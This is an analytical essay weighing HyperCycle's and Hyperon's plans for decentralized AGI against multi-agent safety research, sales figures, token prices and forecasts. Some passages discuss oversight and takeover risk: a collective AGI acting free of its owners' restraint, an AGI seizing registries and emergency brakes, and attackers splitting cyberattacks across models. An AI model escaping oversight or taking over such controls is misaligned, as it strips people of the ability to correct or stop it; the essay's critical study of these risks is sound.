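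Profit also rewards whatever sells, which may not be safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The problem would be acute among agents with Saliba's 100-millisecond limit, because an agent that spent half a second on a safety check would lose the customer. The researchers suggest safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more, but buyers would have to value the certificate more than speed.

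### Decentralized or democratic

Saliba distinguishes "decentralized" from "democratic". A majority in a democracy can make rules for everyone, whereas on HyperCycle, as he describes it, owners make the rules for their own nodes and nobody votes on them. He thinks most blockchain governance resembles shareholders voting in a company. The network's only general requirement is that nodes follow the communication protocol, because otherwise they can't communicate with each other.

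Goertzel accepts voting but doesn't want any one voting system to control the future of superintelligence. He would let many smaller networks try different methods, and the governance of the whole would emerge from them. A group running Hyperon might have its own rules for reaching agreement, separate from those of the HyperCycle nodes it used. The abstract of Lifeboat Foundation's talk *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026) also describes tools that would let communities audit and constrain an AGI, and blockchain-based decisions about important upgrades.

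The difference would matter if an owner misused an AI. Under Saliba's approach, no majority could seize or stop that owner's nodes. Other agents could refuse to deal with the owner, and Saliba expects reputation to guide them. But a record of completed jobs wouldn't show whether the jobs were harmless, and two owners with bad intentions could still trade with each other.

### Could a billion owners agree on something bad?

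Saliba's main argument for safety is that a billion people could never agree to do something terrible. If one organization reached AGI first, he told Rutt, it might decide to eliminate people with beards, and a vastly superior machine would find a way to do it. If the whole world owned the AGI, humanity's inability to agree about ethics would become a strength, because nobody could persuade everyone else to go along.

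This works for harms that need wide agreement, but many harms don't need it. If one person in a million wanted to do serious damage, a billion owners would include about 1,000 such people, and none of them would need the others' permission. The network could even help them hire skills they lacked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can split a cyberattack into steps and give them to different models, so the task each model receives may look harmless.

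Saliba replies that the rest of the network would be stronger. If the most powerful single party reached 63 on a scale of 100 and everyone else together reached 99, the others could overpower it. But they would have to notice the danger and cooperate in time, and defence would have to be about as easy as attack. Biological weapons are a hard case. Goertzel acknowledged on the podcast that people fear open research on pathogens, and answered that secret government laboratories aren't a safe alternative. But opening up the research would leave those laboratories in place and add more people who could misuse it.

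A network can also have fewer owners than nodes. Saliba himself says Microsoft would have well over 100,000 nodes, all under one management. And a billion people who can't agree to do anything bad may also fail to agree to switch off a dangerous system.

A deeper problem is that Saliba expects the collective AGI to be free to decide for itself what is best, in which case disagreement among its owners would no longer restrain it. He thinks a more intelligent system would probably make better decisions, and would have no reason to fight people for matter or energy when there is far more beyond Earth. But resources on Earth are closer, which could give it a reason. Hammond and colleagues also mention the "orthogonality thesis", the view that a system's goals are independent of its abilities. If that is right, more intelligence would make an AI better at reaching its goals without making those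 goals kinder.

Goertzel has a fuller answer, because he has thought about how to give an AI good goals. He believes developers can build an architecture inclined towards compassion, then reinforce that inclination by giving early systems work in fields like healthcare and education. Hyperon could also use a language model trained to imitate human ethical judgment. In experiments that Goertzel and colleagues describe, language models were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. A separate reasoning system would check the model's output, since people can trick language models. Goertzel recognizes that knowledge of ethics isn't enough, because people often know what is right and still put themselves first.

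These ideas might make an AI's goals better, but they don't require decentralized ownership, since a single company could use all of them. Having a billion owners also wouldn't guarantee their use.

### Research on systems of many agents

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't start it. Their owners were competitors who hadn't coordinated. Hammond and colleagues add that large numbers of apparently different agents may rely on the same few AI models and so make the same mistakes at the same time. A billion owners would offer less protection if most of their agents ran on three or four models.

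The choice of model can also affect whether agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents played a repeated game where each could gain by exploiting the others. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, while Google's Gemini agents were often below 60%. All three groups played under the same rules, so a well-designed network may not be enough to make its members cooperate.

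Hammond and colleagues consider it possible but speculative that a group of agents could develop goals that none of its members has, and they know of no example among advanced AI agents. The same uncertainty applies to Saliba's hope that a general intelligence will emerge from trade.

Tomašev and colleagues take that possibility seriously. They call it "patchwork AGI" and cite earlier work on distributed AI that Goertzel co-wrote. In their example, one agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a coordinator writes the report. No agent could do the whole job alone. If such a network gradually became able to do almost everything, people might not notice, because there would be no single system to test.

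They agree with Saliba that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one large AI, because its transactions take place in the open rather than inside a single machine. But the market they would build differs sharply from the one he describes:

| | Proposed safe market | HyperCycle, as Saliba describes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can join** | Agents that meet safety standards and have a legally identified owner | Any AI, including anonymous agents |
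| **Outside contact** | Controlled, with human approval for important actions | Open to AI anywhere |
| **Records** | A tamper-proof log of transactions and decisions | Each node keeps its own proofs |
| **Emergencies** | Automatic brakes, up to a pause of the whole market | Owners alone control their nodes |
| **Cost of an exchange** | Possibly a small tax, to discourage spam and sudden crashes | As close to zero as possible |

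Saliba and Tomašev and colleagues disagree directly about the cost of an exchange. Saliba wants to remove friction, while Tomašev and colleagues fear that a network with almost none could grow faster than its safeguards. Even a tax of 0.01 cent would double the price of Saliba's translated page.

Under the plan by Tomašev and colleagues, somebody has to run the registry and the emergency brakes, and powerful people or the AGI itself could take them over. Saliba and Goertzel would recognize this weakness. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge it and propose several independent overseers, but they leave open how to keep those overseers honest. Goertzel's idea of letting communities audit and constrain an AGI is a possible compromise, but it would be hard to combine with Saliba's aim of building a network that nobody can stop.

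## What sales, use and later events show

Saliba expects profit to attract owners to the network, and he says a great many have bought licences. Much less public information is available about what those licences earn.

### How one node becomes 1,024

To set up a HyperCycle "node factory", an owner buys a node licence and pairs it with 1,024 HYPC. The factory starts with one node and doubles every six to twelve months, so it takes ten doublings, or five to ten years, to reach the maximum of 1,024 nodes. The owner also has to keep the node online, do computation and build a reputation. Saliba said on the Mindplex Podcast that HyperCycle had fixed these rules in the software and could no longer change them.

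The extra nodes are licences rather than machines, and can run in the cloud. Early buyers learned about the doubling only after they had paid. So when Saliba later speaks of "node factories" instead of nodes, he is probably counting the same licences under a new name.

### Over half a million licences

Saliba's sales figures rose quickly:

- **February 2024:** more than 300,000 licences, up from 500 when he took over in October 2022, as he told Pandey, in *Navigating the AI Revolution*
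- **May 2024:** 411,000 nodes, on the Mindplex Podcast
- **September 2024:** over 500,000 node factories, on The Jim Rutt Show
- **April 2025:** over 600,000 node factories, in his later interview with Pandey

All four figures come from the seller, and HackerNoon's notices under both Pandey interviews disclose that the writer has a vested interest.

Saliba told Rutt that a single licence cost $160, that people bought 512 of them for $46,000 (about $90 each), and that a licence with its HYPC came to about $1,000. At those prices, 500,000 licences would have brought in $45–80 million before any HYPC, though the true figure may be lower because early buyers got discounts. Saliba said the revenue had paid for investments in 21 companies. This may be a substantial business, but its customers are people who hope to sell AI services, so their purchases don't show demand for those services.

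### Sold, running and earning

In February 2024 Saliba said that owners had paired 100 million HYPC with licences and were running them on real machines. At 1,024 HYPC each, that is enough for about 98,000 licences, or a third of those he had sold. In September he told Rutt that most buyers didn't run their nodes, and attributed this to laziness.

A running node isn't necessarily earning. The process Saliba calls "tilling" records that a node is online. When he spoke to Pandey in early 2024, several months after the network had gone live, HyperCycle was still adding the ability to do paid AI work. He mentioned business clients in Paraguay and Finland, but they were going to provide computing power, not buy it.

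The first real marketplace had not yet launched when Robert Moir of HyperCycle spoke to DL News, apparently in 2025. HyperCycle was preparing it with a partner, HyperPG, under the name HMS. Moir said HMS would earn money only if the nodes did, and that the task was "proving the model".

An operator can publish large node counts before any work arrives. HPEC DAO's *Node Factories Explained*, for example, lists 74 factories on Ethereum, "designed to expand" to 75,776 nodes. Each factory has a counterpart on Base, for a total of 148. The guide specifies who gets 80%, 40% or 20% of the revenue but doesn't state how much revenue there is.

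In its developer guide, HyperCycle describes uptime and explorer services that outsiders could use to count live nodes. A count of jobs that unrelated customers paid for would be more useful.

### Who would pay $10 a month?

Saliba gave Rutt an example in which each node earns $10 a month, so a full factory earns about $10,000 a month. At that rate, the factory would earn back its $1,000 purchase price every three days.

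The example works for one owner, but the total is enormous if everyone succeeds. Saliba didn't calculate it, but his own figures give:

500,000 factories × 1,024 nodes × $10 × 12 months ≈ $61 billion a year

That is the income of 512 million nodes. If it all came from translation at 0.01 cent a page, the nodes would have to translate 614 trillion pages a year, or about 210 a day for every person on Earth. Agents could buy from each other, but one owner's income would then be another's expense. If owners are to keep $10 per node each month, the whole $61 billion a year has to come from outside the network.

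He was even more optimistic on the Mindplex Podcast. He asked whether a $3,000 purchase of hardware and software could grow to a million dollars in five years, and answered yes, with a lot of hard work. That would require a return of about 220% a year. He thought ten years "most likely" with less effort, which would still require about 79% a year.

The doubling rule also limits how much the network can have grown. A factory that had run without a break since October 2023 would have doubled three to six times by December 2026, giving it 8 to 64 nodes. Saliba told Pandey in 2025 that more than 600 million nodes were "inevitable". The software allows that many, but only if owners keep their factories running for years, and they have little reason to do so without customers.

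### Customers and the price of HYPC

HyperCycle's customer numbers are hard to reconcile. Saliba said in April 2025 that it supported over 1,000 small and medium-sized businesses. A press release in May reported more than 4,000 registered business clients. In September, Khaleej Times' *Hypercycle International relocates headquarters to Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that over 1,000 companies were using its products. The May figure may include businesses that only signed up.

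The Khaleej Times article, which reads like company publicity, also says that one client had a HyperCycle-powered app with more than 65 million users. It doesn't name the client or explain what HyperCycle does in the app. It values the company at over $2.5 billion "according to its 2024 financial results", but gives no revenue or profit.

In the May press release, the Decentralized AI Society (2025), an industry association, announced that its member CETI AI would host a node factory on its behalf. The society hoped the fees would build a long-term endowment, and its chairman, Michael Casey, said the node would offer a view of how the agent economy was developing. But the deal came about through HyperCycle's membership contribution to the society, so it isn't good evidence of independent demand. The announcement also came before the node had earned anything.

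HYPC has lost nearly all its value. Saliba's prices in September 2024 imply that one token cost roughly 80–90 cents. By 10 May 2026 it was worth about 0.8 cents, according to FXEmpire's *HyperCycle*. The 1,024 tokens needed for a factory, which had cost over $800, then cost about $8.40.

However, the token's price doesn't measure use. Speculators can raise it while nobody uses the network, and a low price makes it easier to start a factory. Saliba's comparison of HYPC to an armoured truck also implies that the token's price needn't follow the value of the money it carries.

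### Hyperon's new partner

Goertzel said in 2024 that Hyperon could run on HyperCycle nodes, since Hyperon can run on any platform that supports ordinary software containers. The two teams had planned a closer integration in Istanbul, which was a much larger job. There is no good evidence that they finished it, and Goertzel has since paired Hyperon with a different network.

SingularityNET is building its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, with its partners in the ASI Alliance. On 13 November 2025 it joined Fetch.ai and CUDOS, a computing company, to unveil an early developers' version of the chain and the first alpha release of Hyperon, according to Yellow's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveils DevNet For AI-Native Blockchain Applications*. ASI:Chain keeps a ledger in the form of a "blockDAG", in which several blocks can be added side by side instead of in a single line. It also divides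 the network into shards, each of which can have its own method of reaching agreement.

In DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said agents need a chain that handles computing, memory, small payments and disputes. Hyperon would provide a shared "brain space" and ASI:Chain the economic layer. He didn't mention HyperCycle. His call for a chain is a considerable change from 2024, when he wanted a base without any global ledger for the alliance's network, although a shard could in principle still connect to HyperCycle.

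The Istanbul plan and ASI:Chain share some parts. The plan relied on translating MeTTa into Rholang, the language used for ASI:Chain's contracts. The roadmap in the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* listed an alpha version of a MeTTa-to-Rholang translator as complete by April 2026.

The roadmap still marked the first Hyperon shard, the computing shard, the agent marketplace and outside audits as "Not Started". In *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026), BlockEden.xyz expected the main network in late 2026 or early 2027.

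### The ASI Alliance loses a founder

The alliance was meant to show that independent projects could work together under one token. SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol began merging their tokens into Fetch.ai's FET in July 2024, and CUDOS joined later that year. Saliba told Rutt he hoped people could soon use the alliance's currency on HyperCycle too.

Ocean left the alliance in October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean had withdrawn its directors with immediate effect and wanted a separate token economy. Ocean said Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the OCEAN tokens in a community treasury into FET, and that it refused because an independent body owned the treasury. Ocean also called the alliance slow and more interested in show than in products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this, according to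 Forkast.

Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* described an analysis by Bubblemaps, a firm that traces transactions. Bubblemaps found that wallets linked to Ocean had converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, then sent nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or a private dealer. Such transfers usually come before a sale but don't prove one. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorized transfers and offered a $250,000 bounty for information.

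Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS as the alliance's remaining members and mentions continuing litigation. CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* reports that FET was trading at about 10 cents in mid-2026, with all the tokens in circulation worth $217.5 million.

The dispute is relevant to Goertzel's hope that many groups with their own rules can together govern the whole well. Ocean was able to leave, which is a strength of a loose alliance. But three organizations with similar aims couldn't agree about one treasury, and a network controlling AGI would have far more owners and much more to disagree about.

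### Agents that pay through a ledger

Saliba argues for TODA/IP on the grounds that ledgers are too slow and expensive for AI agents. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, has taken the opposite approach. Saliba had noticed its work on AI payments by 2024, when he told Rutt that Coinbase's software for USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, could be one of the interchangeable payment parts in a HyperCycle node.

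In 2025 Coinbase released x402, which builds payment into an ordinary web request. An agent requests a service, and the server replies with a price and status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached, typically in USDC. A service called a facilitator can then check the payment and settle it on a blockchain.

This does much of what Saliba wants, but it usually involves a middleman and always leaves an entry on a ledger. It is least suited to very small payments, since a ledger fee of a tenth of a cent would be ten times the price of Saliba's translated page.

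A seller can avoid that by taking a deposit. If an agent paid $1 in advance for 10,000 pages, the same fee would be 0.1% of the total. The agent would have to trust the seller with up to $1, which is a small risk if the seller has a reputation to protect. HyperCycle's own developer guide also describes customers paying from a balance. Agents would therefore need a ledgerless network mainly for tiny purchases from sellers they will never use again, and it isn't clear how common those will be.

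Payment counts would be a poor test of which system is winning, because an owner can have two agents pay each other thousands of times at little cost. Purchases by unrelated customers would be much better evidence.

Google's A2A protocol also lets agents from different developers communicate. Saliba welcomed it in his 2025 interview with Pandey and said it expanded HyperCycle's reach by over 40%, but didn't explain the figure. A2A might bring HyperCycle more customers, but it also lets agents work together without HyperCycle.

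### The race with the large laboratories

Goertzel said on the Mindplex Podcast in May 2024 that ChatGPT "does not do breakthrough science", and that it wrote bad, derivative poems and basic Python code. He was contrasting ChatGPT with his own practical test for AGI.

That contrast is out of date for science. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The artistic half of Goertzel's test is harder to judge.

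GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted September's claims that AGI had arrived, had also done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. The AGI Society reported that it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. These puzzles don't test for the self-improvement that Saliba's definition requires.

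Models from one centralized company, OpenAI, produced both the proof and the puzzle scores. Saliba told Rutt that the whole world would reach AGI before any single organization did, but by late 2026 the large laboratories were well ahead of anything running on HyperCycle or ASI:Chain.

Goertzel had argued that nobody would agree to slow AGI down, but in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to do so. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, more cautiously. The White House objected. Goertzel (2026) called the proposal "dubious" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He may still be right, since a joint appeal isn't a slowdown, but the idea has more support among his competitors than he expected.

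### Dated forecasts

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Goertzel and colleagues, 2023:** decentralized tools for Hyperon in full production by 2025 | Missed: Hyperon reached its first alpha in November 2025, and its shard on ASI:Chain hadn't been started by April 2026 |
| **Saliba, February 2024:** machines involved in 90% of transactions by 2026 | Almost certainly wrong, if he meant payments |
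| **Goertzel, May 2024:** AGI within a few years of 2029 | Open |
| **Saliba, September 2024:** AGI by 2028 | Open |
| **Goertzel, 2025:** AGI in one to three years | Open until 2028 |

Saliba's 90% forecast is ambiguous because his wording to Pandey was garbled. But people make hundreds of billions of card payments a year, so machines would have to make trillions to reach 90%.

The three AGI forecasts look more plausible now than when Saliba and Goertzel made them. The two men could still disagree about whether the forecasts had come true, because they would judge them by different criteria.
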